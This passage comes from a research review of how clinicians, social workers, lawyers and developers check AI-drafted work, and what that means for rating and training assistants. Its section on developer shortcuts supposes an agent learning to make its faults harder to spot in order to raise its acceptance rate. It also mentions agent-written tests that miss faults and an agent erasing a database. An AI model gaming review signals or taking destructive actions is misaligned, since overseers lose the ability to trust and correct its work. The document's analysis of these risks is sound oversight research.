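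### Social workers and their own case files

Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Social Service with AI*, used a substitute for watching live casework. In November 2023, they ran design workshops with 27 staff from two social service agencies in a Southeast Asian country, then built a prototype on OpenAI's GPT-4. In May 2024, 24 staff from one of the agencies brought anonymised files on recent clients and tried the prototype in small groups, explaining their thinking as they went. The researchers call this a simulated contextual inquiry.

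At the workshops, staff raised general worries, such as client privacy, inaccurate output and the loss of critical thinking among junior workers. They became much more specific when they had their own cases in front of them. One social worker read the tool's assessment of a family conflict and asked, "Where is the violence?" Staff at this agency put the risk of harm first in every assessment, and the draft had left it out. An expert rater with the same file could have caught the omission, and a careful lay rater might have too.

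Other faults had more to do with the client. The tool recommended a family therapy workshop for a client whose social worker knew they were reluctant to accept outside help. It recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, which asks people to examine their own patterns of thought, for a client who, in their social worker's judgement, lacked the intellectual capacity for it. Both suggestions might look sensible to an outsider. An expert rater could have spotted the first mistake only if the file mentioned the client's reluctance. A senior social worker also pointed out that staff, unlike the tool, knew how the local parenting workshops ran and could tell which would suit a client.

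The tool should always put safety risks first, so it should not have left out the violence. It is less clear how the tool should avoid suggesting unsuitable therapy. It could ask what the client has already tried or refused before recommending anything, but a busy social worker may not welcome another list of questions.

Staff liked much of what they saw. Several said they could copy and paste the tool's reports because so much of their paperwork follows fixed formats, and newer workers appreciated suggestions for cases they didn't know how to take forward. But these were demonstrations, with no client waiting and no report due. Some groups also included supervisors, so junior staff may have been reluctant to admit how much they would rely on the tool. The model is now old, and a newer one might well have flagged the violence, but it would still lack any information a social worker had never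 written down.

### What companies can learn from use

Companies have far more opportunity than academics to see how their staff use AI, but they haven't always looked closely. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers more than 20 organisations studied between 2023 and 2025, most of them large and long established. Its evidence is less direct than that of the studies above because it comes from interviews, often with managers.

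Across industries, Armstrong and Shah found workers moving from doing a task to supervising it. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, an AI tool drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. MFS, an investment firm, planned to have AI draft answers to prospective clients' questions by predicting what the firm's experts would say, and to have staff who knew the subject correct them. Both arrangements depend on someone who can tell when a plausible draft is wrong.

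Companies first judged their AI tools by how many employees used them. As budgets tightened, many began to count the hours saved. Neither number measures the quality of the work. Armstrong and Shah found no company with a method for valuing the general-purpose tools that employees could use as they liked. Some managers argued that quality or new abilities mattered more than time saved.

One retailer gave shop staff a chatbot to answer questions about products and stock, and found that they also asked it personal questions that revealed insecurities about the job or tensions in their team. The people who built the tool hadn't expected this, so they would have had no reason to put such questions in front of raters. Nobody would have judged how the chatbot should respond to a worried employee, or whether it should pass anything on to a manager.

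Penda Health, which runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, learned about timing from its earlier systems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda began with decision trees that reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of patients, so Penda tried an early assistant based on a language model. Care improved somewhat, but Penda concluded that the assistant had to step in at key decisions without causing *alert fatigue*, in which people who see too many warnings start to ignore them. Penda designed the next version, AI Consult, to do this.

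A medically trained rater could judge whether one of these warnings is correct and clear, but whether it is worth an interruption depends on what the clinician is doing and how many warnings have already appeared that day. Sometimes it is best to show no warning, and a rater who must choose between two written answers can't choose that.

### Workers who hide their AI use

All these studies depend on people being willing to show how they use AI, and many workers would rather not. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in jobs ranging from law to marketing. A trainee solicitor kept quiet about AI around older colleagues, who looked down on it. A cybersecurity engineer didn't want to admit to using it while her employer's AI policy was still a draft.

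Stigma wasn't the only reason people hid their use of AI. Some interviewees saw the ability to remove every trace of it as a sign of professional skill. A lecturer kept words such as "delves" out of his writing because he recognized them as signs of AI use in his students' work. Another man used AI to solve a colleague's spreadsheet problem and didn't correct her when she took him for a genius.

Concealment makes surveys and interviews less reliable. Xia and colleagues cite research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. Some of that gap could come from overestimating what others do, but embarrassment is a likely cause too. In *Studying LLMs-in-use*, Alcaras and Ricci argue that the climate around AI encourages workers to report what they should do rather than what they do. Partly for this reason, they held their meetings away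 from the workplace and used conversation logs as well as memories. But participants donated those logs, so they could still leave out anything they didn't want to discuss.

People can also be sincerely wrong about their own work. Huang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower with it. An interviewer who relied on their estimates would have got the direction of the effect wrong. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer hold.

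Observation avoids this problem, but people who hide their AI use from their managers are unlikely to let a researcher watch them. Xia and colleagues excluded people whose employers banned AI, so even their study probably missed some of the most secretive users. Volunteers usually know what careful practice looks like and can follow it for 45 minutes. Field studies therefore probably overstate how thoroughly professionals check AI output and understate how often they use AI in ways their employers wouldn't allow.

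Session logs capture work with no researcher present, but they can also mislead when people hide their use of AI. If the lecturer deleted "delves" from an AI draft, the log would show a style correction. That would be partly true, since he said he wanted the writing to sound like his own. But he would also be trying to avoid getting caught, and a developer who trained on the edit would teach the assistant to help users hide their use of AI.

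## Interviews with clinicians and social workers who sign AI-drafted records

An interviewer can ask why the lecturer deleted "delves", which no log would record. Clinicians and social workers are good people to interview because they sign records that others act on. A surgeon or a judge may rely on a single sentence years later, and whoever signed it will have to answer for it.

### Thirty clinicians in California

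In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used an ambient scribe called Abridge in outpatient clinics. Half worked in primary care and half in specialties such as rheumatology, neurology and cancer care, and 27 had used the scribe in more than 50 consultations. In interviews of about 45 minutes in early 2026, the clinicians explained how and why they change drafts before signing. The team sorted their answers into four motives and counted how many clinicians mentioned each.

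| Motive for editing | Primary care (of 15) | Specialists (of 15) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the record accurate | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Make it precise and complete enough for the specialty | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Meet billing, legal and evidence standards | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Make it professional and quick to review | 13 | 13 | 26 |

The interview method probably raised these counts. Interviewers showed clinicians examples of five common kinds of edit, which the team had found earlier by comparing drafts with signed notes, and asked them to explain the changes. Someone who has just seen a draft with a missing "likely" will probably talk about certainty, whether or not it troubles them on an ordinary day. The counts therefore show that most clinicians recognise these motives, but not how often each one leads to an edit. None of the five kinds of edit was specifically about billing, so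 clinicians may have raised that subject with less prompting.

Specialists mentioned accuracy less often than primary care clinicians did, but the groups were small. If clinicians in both groups were equally likely to mention it, a gap at least this wide would appear about 14% of the time. Two interviewees checked the team's interpretation of the findings, but both were co-authors of the paper, so the check wasn't independent.

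### Norms for a medical note

Clinicians want a note to express only as much certainty as the evidence supports. One said they can't write that a patient's nerve damage is "due to" diabetes, only that it is "likely due to" diabetes, because there are always other possibilities. A specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out. This wording can affect the patient's care, because a colleague who reads that diabetes is the cause may stop looking for others, such as an easily treated vitamin deficiency.

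Several clinicians felt that the scribe removed this caution. One described saying "possibly" aloud and getting a draft in which the diagnosis was definite. Another found that the draft presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless they said outright that the tests were meant to confirm it. A careful lay rater with the transcript could spot the missing "possibly". Spotting the other error takes medical training, because the doctor never voiced the doubt and a reader has to infer it from the decision to order tests. Raters might not reward the caution even if they noticed it, since Chatbot Arena voters slightly prefer confident answers.

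Clinicians hedge partly to match the evidence and partly to protect themselves if the diagnosis is wrong. They might add "likely" for either reason, so we can't tell the motive from the edit alone. Whether an assistant should copy the self-protective habit is a separate question.

Clinicians also record *pertinent negatives*, which are relevant symptoms or past illnesses that the patient denied when asked. For example, a headache is less worrying without a fever and a stiff neck, but if the note mentions neither, the next doctor can't tell whether the patient said no or nobody asked. Several clinicians at Irvine added negatives that the draft had left out, and some found that it omitted screening questions unless the answer was positive. A good summary normally leaves out things that didn't happen, so a lay rater might well prefer the draft without the negatives, while an expert rater would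 be more likely to notice that they were missing.

A good note separates what the patient reports from what the clinician finds, usually by putting the patient's history in one section and the examination, test results, and clinician's assessment and plan in others. An AI draft put one clinician's own diagnosis in the history "as if the patient said it". Other drafts put results that the patient had only recalled in the test results section. A patient's memory that a scan was clear is weaker evidence than the scan itself, so a later reader needs to know which one the note is based on.

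Clinicians also learn that a note shouldn't read like a transcript. One specialist asks patients about black stool but wants the note to say that the patient "denies melena", the medical term for the dark, tarry stool that bleeding in the gut can cause. Nobody in the room used that word, so a grader who checked the note's terms against the conversation could mark down the note the specialist prefers. Clinicians also shortened the drafts, which one called "too wordy and paragraphy".

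A complete note contains different things in different specialties. Rheumatologists want to see whether disease activity is low, moderate or high. One psychiatry clinician, who works out what patients mean from what they say, found the drafts "severely lacking" in such nuance. A neurosurgeon has to show that a patient has already tried physical therapy for a certain number of weeks, or the insurer may not approve the operation. A surgeon rating the note might know such rules exist, but would need to know the patient's insurer to check the note against them.

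### How drafts go wrong

Some of the worst errors came from attributing speech to the wrong person. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came in to deal with messages about a different patient's chemotherapy, and the discussion ended up in the note. Both errors could look plausible to a reader. Anyone who had been in the room would recognize them, but if the transcript also names the wrong speaker, a rater can check every line of the note against it and find nothing wrong.

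Clinicians also described drafts that turned passing remarks into diagnoses. The scribe picked up keywords and listed them as separate conditions, split one condition into several, or added an old illness to the current assessment because somebody had mentioned it. An expert rater who read the transcript could catch most of these errors. The errors are serious because later doctors may treat the list of diagnoses as a summary of what is wrong with the patient.

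Drafts can also mislead by putting a correct fact in the wrong place. One specialist prescribes drugs for an overactive bladder, but drafts linked them to the patient's repeated urinary infections, which made the treatment look inappropriate. Patients also correct themselves as they talk, and some drafts kept the first version unless the doctor repeated the correction aloud.

Doctors elsewhere describe similar problems without having seen the Irvine examples. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), Huang, Jelich and colleagues studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, who used six different scribes between them. The researchers shadowed five at work and had the other 12 demonstrate their usual routine, then asked each doctor about their own use. Fourteen said that scribes left out information nobody had said aloud, such as where a patient was pointing.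 Ten said that stray remarks, for example about family members, got into the notes. All 17 dealt with transcription errors. This makes it less likely that the Irvine complaints were just a product of the examples. However, the Toronto interviews date from autumn 2024, and the scribes may have improved since.

Clinicians compensate by changing how they speak, as doctors in the English pilot did. Ten clinicians at Irvine described gestures aloud, for example by telling a patient who pointed to their right arm that there seemed to be a rash there. Guo and colleagues warn that medical terms spoken for the scribe could confuse patients. However, ten doctors in Toronto thought explaining their reasoning aloud helped patients understand it.

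### Notes in somebody else's voice

A clinician may find nothing wrong with a draft and still feel that it isn't theirs. *Listening to the note* (Van Tiem, Cramer and Iverson, 2026) reports interviews with 24 clinicians at a large academic medical centre in Iowa, eight from a pilot of an ambient scribe and 16 from the wider roll-out. Like the clinicians at Irvine, they found some sections too long and others lacking in detail, but they also felt that their notes had lost their "voice". They used notes to show expertise, to manage the impression they made on colleagues and supervisors, and to communicate sensitive findings.

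These uses can coexist with the wish for standard, professional notes at Irvine, because a profession can fix the terms and layout of a note and still let its members decide what to stress and how to phrase it. A rater who has never read a clinician's other notes can't tell whether a draft sounds like that clinician. A developer could supply some earlier notes for comparison, but the rater still wouldn't learn from them which supervisor the clinician was trying to impress.

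Intensive care staff had different worries, mainly because much of what they discuss never reaches the record. For *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 staff at the University of California, Los Angeles, including doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists. None of the intensive care units there had an AI scribe yet, and the interviewers began with a demonstration, so the answers describe hopes and fears rather than experience.

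Most of the intensive care staff were optimistic about AI scribes. They hoped for fuller records, whereas outpatient clinicians complained of long drafts. They said the reasoning behind decisions gets lost between the team's discussion and the written note, and that staff don't routinely document handovers. But they wanted to know who would keep the recordings. One trainee compared the scribe to a panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Others expected colleagues to choose their words more carefully, so the notes could be fuller but the discussion more guarded.

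One senior doctor found writing notes painful but said that it "helps me to crystallize my thinking". If so, even a perfect draft could take away something that helps this doctor think.

### Social workers and an invented risk

Social workers in Britain have taken up similar tools quickly. The Christian charity CARE reports in its summary *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 85 local authorities use them in social care. The figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that published *Scribe and prejudice?* in February 2026. The Institute held 39 interviews across 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law.

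Sources differ on who the 39 interviewees were. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, describes them as social workers, including some senior staff. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Institute, described them more fully in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar for people who work in children's care. He said most were social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were senior managers who buy or evaluate them and experts from industry and universities. So fewer than 39 people were describing records they had signed themselves.

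The most serious error they reported was an invented risk of suicide. One social worker found that a draft recorded suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. CARE reports that such warnings have appeared in official records, but in the case Bruff described, the social worker removed the passage before the note reached the council's system.

Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports that the legal charity JUSTICE fears that, if nobody caught such an error, a family court could treat suicidal thoughts that a parent never expressed as part of the evidence for taking a child into care. The parent could deny having said this, but the court might have no recording to check, because some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE adds that people could also dispute accurate records, knowing that nobody could prove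 them wrong. She attributes part of the risk to the tools' design, because language models fill gaps with plausible text when the audio is poor or contains long silences.

A lay rater with the transcript could have caught the invented passage, since anyone can see that nobody mentioned suicide. But the rater would have no reason to know that the record might be kept longer than the recording. An assistant that marked inaudible passages would serve the court better than one that guessed at them, even if the guesses were usually right and made the note read more smoothly.

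Social workers also complained about tone, describing AI text as "very academic and very formal" and "not as person-centred" as it should be. Person-centred writing treats its subject as an individual with their own views, not just a set of problems. Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that one social worker called the tool's way of referring to children in her care horrific and spent a lot of time correcting it. He added that the profession is still arguing about what good language in records looks like, so a developer couldn't look up the standard.

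Drafts also included the weather or a family's pets when the important point was that a child's parents were having intense arguments. Some of this depends on how people set up the tool. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work for the Scottish council of Dumfries and Galloway, said at the same webinar that the template for general meetings keeps remarks about football, while the one for formal supervision removes them. His council also gave its supplier 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes as models. Passing on a tacit norm this way takes fairly little effort, but the assistant will learn the preferences of whoever picks the examples.

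### Whose assessment is it?

Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist, and insists that staff edit and take responsibility for every note. The comparison fits a transcript better than a summary, because a typist doesn't decide which of a family's troubles matters most. A social worker can approve every fact in a drafted summary and still sign a judgment they would not have reached alone. CASCAIDr reports the Institute's concern that slanted emphasis or a distorted account could influence court decisions and make it harder for people to challenge what a record says about them.

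Some social workers keep the judgment for themselves by using the tool only to record a meeting and then writing the report. Others never record the client but dictate their own account afterwards, sometimes in the car. The finished records may look similar, but in these cases the professional decides what matters before the tool writes anything.

Morgan also wants managers to check that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI produced them, but the Institute wants AI-generated records to be clearly identifiable. The two aims are compatible if the text is personal and a label shows how it was made. Without a label, the more polished the edits, the harder it would be for a court to see the tool's role.

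### Two minutes or line by line

Everyone agrees that the social worker is responsible for the record. *Scribe and prejudice?* found that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools (in a passage reprinted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*), but that views of the tools' accuracy vary significantly. The amount of checking also varies. Bruff told CELCIS that some people spend two minutes looking for glaring errors and then paste the text into the council's system, while others go through it line by line and take so long that they save no time.

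None of the interviewees thought errors were getting through in their own work, but some said they saw them in their colleagues' work. Some people are probably overrating their checking. The interviews can't show how many, because nobody compared the finished records with the conversations. Councils' own evaluations mostly measure hours saved. A signature shows who is accountable for a sentence, but not whether the signer approved an unchanged sentence or barely read it.

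Rules on when to use the tools vary as well. CASCAIDr reports that some authorities ban them from formal assessments required by law, while others allow or encourage them if the client consents and the social worker reviews the text. Some police forces forbid them in joint meetings. Some social workers wouldn't switch the tool on with a client who has paranoia or schizophrenia, because it could cause distress.

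The Institute recommended shared guidance on using the tools in formal processes. In November 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care announced guidance on how more care services could use digital tools (*New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*, 2026).

### What both groups gain

Despite their complaints, many clinicians and social workers want to keep the tools. Clinicians in Iowa felt more present with patients and more satisfied with their consultations. In Toronto, 14 of the 17 doctors were satisfied with their scribe, and 10 said it helped them listen. One doctor there said that patients with mental health problems felt more heard now that nobody was typing.

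Social workers reported similar benefits. Bruff said that some had halved the time they spent on documents and could finish work at five for the first time in years, although others saved only two or three minutes now and then. Neurodivergent staff found the tools particularly helpful. One social worker used the extra time to message children about ordinary things such as their day at school. In the Dumfries and Galloway pilot, Morgan reported average savings of up to nine hours a week, but he had championed the tool, and the council had not yet repeated its study of how staff spend their time.

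Who benefits from the time AI saves depends partly on what managers do with it. At one authority that bought a tool to reduce its backlog, social workers took on more cases and still worked long hours. At another that wanted to improve work-life balance, social workers went home earlier but didn't necessarily report better work with families.

### One draft, different readers

Clinicians and social workers both want a record to attribute each statement to the right person and leave out anything irrelevant to the case, and both expect to be able to defend what they sign. An assistant could learn these norms for either profession, and most of them can be checked against an accurate transcript. The clinicians talked much more about degrees of certainty than the social workers did, perhaps because their interviewers raised the subject. But a social worker's record could also do harm if it stated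 a suspicion as fact.

The professions differ most sharply over style. Clinicians at Irvine turned everyday speech into medical terms, while social workers removed formal language that they thought distanced them from the family. In a medical note, "patient denies" is a routine way to record a negative answer, but in a social worker's file, "mother denies drinking" could easily read as an accusation.

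Much of this difference comes from who reads the records. One primary care clinician said that notes are mainly for clinicians, even though patients can read them. Morgan sees a social work file as the record of someone's life, which that person may ask to read as an adult. Clinicians also change their style for different readers, and one at Irvine preferred plainer language in the summary that patients take home. Telling an assistant who will read a record may therefore help more than telling it the writer's profession.

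Records can also have several readers with different needs. A mention of the family's dog distracts a manager who has to decide whether a child is safe, but the child may be glad to find it in the file twenty years later. A social worker who knows the family can decide whether to keep the detail, while a rater would have to guess which reader matters more.

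## Interviews with lawyers and developers who answer for AI-assisted work

A social worker who checks an AI-drafted record usually attended the meeting it describes, but lawyers and software developers often have to answer for work they didn't do or see being done, such as a brief that cites cases they haven't read or a change to files they have never opened. They have to decide how much to check, knowing that a thorough check can take as long as doing the work themselves.

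### The duty to verify

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers must understand what an AI tool can and can't do, and must verify its output. How much they check depends on the tool and the task, and they may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Williams (2026) analyses the opinion alongside New York's rules in *From Process to Evidence*.

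The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules from 1 June. Under the order, lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers and shouldn't have to disclose it. Individual courts may also adopt the order's model rule, which requires anyone who used AI to review the paper carefully and independently make sure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Under that rule, their signature certifies that they did this, and the court may punish them if they didn't.

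A notice to lawyers from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) presents this review as a general requirement, although the order leaves it to each court. The difference may be small in practice, because anyone who signs a court paper in New York already certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous argument.

None of this establishes how much checking a lawyer needs to do. Williams describes a Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. He argues that nobody has the evidence lawyers would need to set the right level of checking, such as how often a particular tool fails at a particular task and how easily people notice the failures.

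He also separates errors of commission from errors of omission. An invented case or a misquoted judgment appears in the draft, so a lawyer can look it up. If the draft leaves out a case the court must follow, nothing in the text points to the gap, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

Some errors of commission are also much easier to catch than others. Williams reports a test of AI citation checkers on legal briefs with planted errors. The checkers reliably caught citations to cases that didn't exist, but not misrepresentations of real ones. The checker that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. New York's model rule mainly addresses fabrication, the easiest of these failures to detect.

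### How lawyers say they check

The most careful independent study is *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It interviewed 17 people in US public defence, which provides lawyers for people who can't afford them. They included six law professors and one investigator. All 17 stressed that a person must verify what the AI produces, but ten had never used AI professionally, so many were describing what lawyers should do rather than what they did themselves. One expected colleagues under time pressure to be tempted to accept AI output without checking it. A tracker cited in the paper had linked 509 lawyers to fabricated citations by April 2026.

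Nine interviewees found AI output unhelpful or unreliable for their work. One asked a research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but misrepresented the case. A lay rater would have no reason to doubt such an answer, and an expert rater could catch the error only with access to the case and time to read it.

The defenders were much keener on using AI to review evidence, and 16 of the 17 wanted help with the hours of police video and phone recordings in a case. Those who used AI transcripts could quickly check the wording by searching for a keyword and playing the original recording at that point. This check doesn't catch remarks that the transcript missed, and several interviewees said they would still watch the recordings themselves as a case progressed.

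New Jersey's public defender office reached similar conclusions when it explored using generative AI for everyday work. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that the tools struggled with legal nuance and that lawyers found it hard to verify answers because the tools gave little information about their sources.

Lawyers at large commercial firms have more money for AI tools but face the same problem. Curl's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession* reports conversations with ten lawyers at seven leading US firms. A senior associate asked a junior colleague to double-check AI analysis that was vital to a case, and the check took more time than the AI had saved. Another lawyer checked everything in a clause that let one side end a contract if the other changed owners, but cared much less about small mistakes in an email.

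One associate found AI useful for "the first and last pass". Later edits will catch most mistakes from the first pass, and by the last pass the lawyer knows the case well enough to reject a bad suggestion at a glance. In between, lawyers decide which arguments to make, and they can't judge the AI's choices well until they have mastered the material.

### What lawyers want from an answer

Several of these lawyers wanted answers they could check immediately. A patent litigator in Curl's article told the AI to quote the patent directly, and a corporate associate searched the source document for the quoted words. Curl also recommends links that open the source with the relevant passage highlighted. These features may not make an answer more accurate, but they let the lawyer find out much sooner whether it is right.

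The lawyers also wanted to know what the AI had left out. For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), Swoopes, Gu and Glassman interviewed 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in law. The researchers showed them three prototypes, one of which greys out the less important words in a document but keeps the full text on the page. Of the 14 who compared it with AI summaries, ten preferred the prototype. One objected to summaries because "I don't know what got left out".

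Several also worried about the greyed-out words, since the choice between "must" and "may" can change what a contract requires. One lawyer called the prototype totally useless because lawyers have to read every word, yet preferred AI summaries, which remove most of the words. The demonstrations used academic papers about computing, so nobody tried the prototype on a contract.

Missing authority is a harder problem. Williams cites a New York judge who said a major fault in AI-generated filings is that they fail to follow controlling appellate decisions. An assistant could reduce the risk by searching for binding decisions that go against the client and listing the courts it searched. The lawyer would still have to judge whether the search was good enough, but would know which courts it covered.

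Clients also want advice that fits the risks they are willing to take. The evidence comes mainly from Michele DeStefano's essay *How Lawyers Can Add Value in the Age of AI* (2026), published in The Practice, the magazine of Harvard's Center on the Legal Profession. She draws on 50 interviews with companies' chief legal officers, law firm partners, legal operations staff and executives. One in-house lawyer wanted outside firms to "stop with the zero risk and doing everything by the book". Curl's interviewees also adapted their work to the client. One associate had a client who wanted cheap work and didn't care if it was perfect, so he used more AI and verified only the important parts. For another client, who wanted exhaustive work, he did everything by hand and used AI only to look for creative legal theories.

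A rater comparing two pieces of advice would probably favour the one that covers more risks, unless the prompt said how cautious the client was. Even then, a lawyer who carries the liability has good reason to be more cautious than the client would like. A security director told DeStefano that lawyers "take the liability instead of me".

Some choices are entirely the client's. A defender in Cheong and colleagues' study said that much of a defence strategy has to come from the client. The defender also said that people charged with minor offences in Washington, D.C. have almost no incentive to plead guilty, because the immediate penalties are small but the criminal record lasts. An AI assistant relying only on the statutes could easily recommend the wrong plea deal.

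There is little independent fieldwork on lawyers. None of these four sets of interviews involved watching a lawyer use AI on a live case, and confidentiality makes this hard to arrange. Cheong and colleagues contacted more than 150 lawyers directly and still had low response rates. DeStefano's essay offers career advice, and she runs workshops on the skills it recommends. Much of the remaining evidence comes from companies that sell to lawyers, and it varies widely. Curl notes that Thomson Reuters found 28% of law firms actively using AI, while Clio reported that 79% of legal professionals use AI in their firms.

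### How developers oversee their agents

The best interview study of how developers oversee coding agents is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft, which sells a coding agent. They interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom also worked at Microsoft. The researchers hadn't intended to rely so heavily on colleagues, but developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential work. The five who worked elsewhere described similar experiences. All 17 used agents for work at least weekly, and most had seven or more years of programming experience. They described four kinds of oversight.

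*Setting limits beforehand* covers everything developers do to restrict an agent before giving it a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improved an instruction file that describes the project for the agent. Others used the default settings.

*Planning together* means agreeing on an approach before the agent starts, usually by drafting a plan and splitting the work into small pieces. One developer learned not to leave all the decisions to the agent, because it would make an important technical choice in one part of a project, lose track of it, and choose differently hours later. Another developer wrote the crucial piece of code by hand when the planning stalled, so the agent could build on it.

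Developers rarely watched the agent as it worked. One developer who saw an agent go off course found that correcting it didn't help, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The researchers suspect that developers seldom watched because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The developers Huang and colleagues observed similarly handed over only a few steps at a time.

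They discussed *reviewing afterwards* more than any other kind. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues rely on the developer knowing exactly how the code works when they make decisions in meetings. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. The right amount of checking therefore depends partly on how the code will be used, which a rater can't tell from the code alone.

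These categories partly reflect the interview questions, which covered what developers did before, during and after an agent's run. The difficulties developers described are more informative. Reading somebody else's code takes longer than reading your own, and one developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

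### Shortcuts and what they could teach a model

Developers had so much to review that they took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four, each of which is understandable but can let bad work through.

| Shortcut | Example | How bad work could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the plan | A developer checks the plan and ignores what the agent does in between | The agent departs from a good plan |
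| Trusting the tests | A developer reviews test results because it is quicker than reading the code | The tests, which the agent may have written, miss the fault |
| Skimming | A developer glances over the agent's reasoning and its summary of changes | The summary is neat but leaves something out |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground | A developer ships a feature in a programming language learned within the past month | The code looks fine to someone who can't judge it |

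Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and there is a good case for some of them. One developer argued that nobody would have to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product needed. But that is hard to guarantee, because a test can check only for problems somebody thought of.

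Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but it means very little if both misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

The shortcuts matter for training because a developer's approval is an obvious thing to reward. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, 20 of them with a serious fault, and hurried developers catch half of the faulty ones. They reject 10 changes and accept 90, including 10 bad ones. The agent could raise its acceptance rate to 95% in two ways:

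- **By making fewer mistakes.** If only 10 changes are faulty and developers still catch half, they accept 5 bad changes.
- **By making mistakes that are harder to spot.** If 20 changes are still faulty but developers catch only a quarter, they accept 15 bad changes.

Training that rewards acceptance gives both agents the same score, although the second lets through three times as many faults. Because training strengthens whatever gets accepted, a model can end up gaming usage signals this way without intending to deceive anyone. The interviews show which parts of the work a developer is least likely to check, but they don't show that any agent had learned to game the signal.

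If a company rewards a coding model for passing tests, and developers then approve its work because it passes similar tests, their approval adds little new information. The company could also have experts examine a random sample of accepted changes in full, use tests that the model can neither see nor edit, and compare the model's plan and summary with what it actually changed. These checks take more work than counting approvals, but a sample would be enough to estimate how many faults get through.

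### The cost of checking

For lawyers and developers alike, the benefit of an assistant depends on a simple sum:

time saved = time to do the work unaided − (time to ask + time to check + time to correct)

Suppose a lawyer would take two hours to write a memo without AI. If prompting the AI takes 10 minutes, checking its draft takes 90 and correcting it takes 30, the lawyer loses 10 minutes by using AI. If exact quotations and links to the sources cut the checking to 30 minutes, the lawyer saves 50 minutes, even though the draft contains the same errors. Williams uses the term *verification-value paradox* for cases where checking cancels out most of the time AI saves.

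The effort needed to check an answer therefore depends on the answer as well as on who checks it, and is separate from whether the answer is correct. Nvidia's raters, for example, scored correctness and clarity but not how long it took to establish that an answer was correct. A developer of AI assistants could measure this by planting errors in some answers, timing experts as they check them, and counting the errors they find. If it measured only time, it might reward answers that people check quickly just because they look trustworthy, such as a legal memo with a genuine quotation that doesn't support its point.

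Each profession has some easy checks, but they miss different things. A developer can run the code and rerun the tests after every change. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a case exists, but has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument. Clinicians can compare a draft note with their own memory of the consultation, which takes little effort if they do it the same day, but they can't use memory to check a past test result they never saw.

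Mistakes also have different consequences in software and law. Developers can often fix a fault after release, although agents have occasionally done damage that was hard to undo, such as erasing a database. Litigators face opponents who look for errors to exploit, and one partner in Curl's article thought this was why the firm's corporate lawyers had adopted AI faster than its litigators.

Checking can also get harder as people hand over more of the work. A senior litigator told Curl that it was sometimes harder to remember a case after using AI than after reading everything, and went back to reading documents in full. A partner wondered whether junior lawyers who had never prepared the documents for closing a deal would know enough to catch mistakes in them. The developer who struggled with the font size had a similar problem. An assistant could help by making only small changes, so that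 people have less unfamiliar work to review.

A public defender told Cheong and colleagues that an AI tool for the courtroom would have to be almost perfectly reliable, because a lawyer can't stop mid-argument to check its output.

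## What clinicians change in AI-drafted notes

Clinicians can correct an AI-drafted note before signing it. Where a hospital keeps both the draft and the signed note, researchers can compare them and count the changes without relying on anyone's memory. The comparison doesn't show why a clinician made a change or whether the change was right.

### Two hundred edited notes

The team that interviewed clinicians at Irvine had already made this comparison in the same health system. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 200 notes from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Two commercial AI scribes had drafted the notes between September 2024 and August 2025. Software marked 1,804 places where someone had inserted, deleted or replaced words. The researchers grouped these into 713 *edit units*, each the smallest run of whole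 sentences that contained a change. Eight coders labelled every unit with whichever of 11 codes applied.

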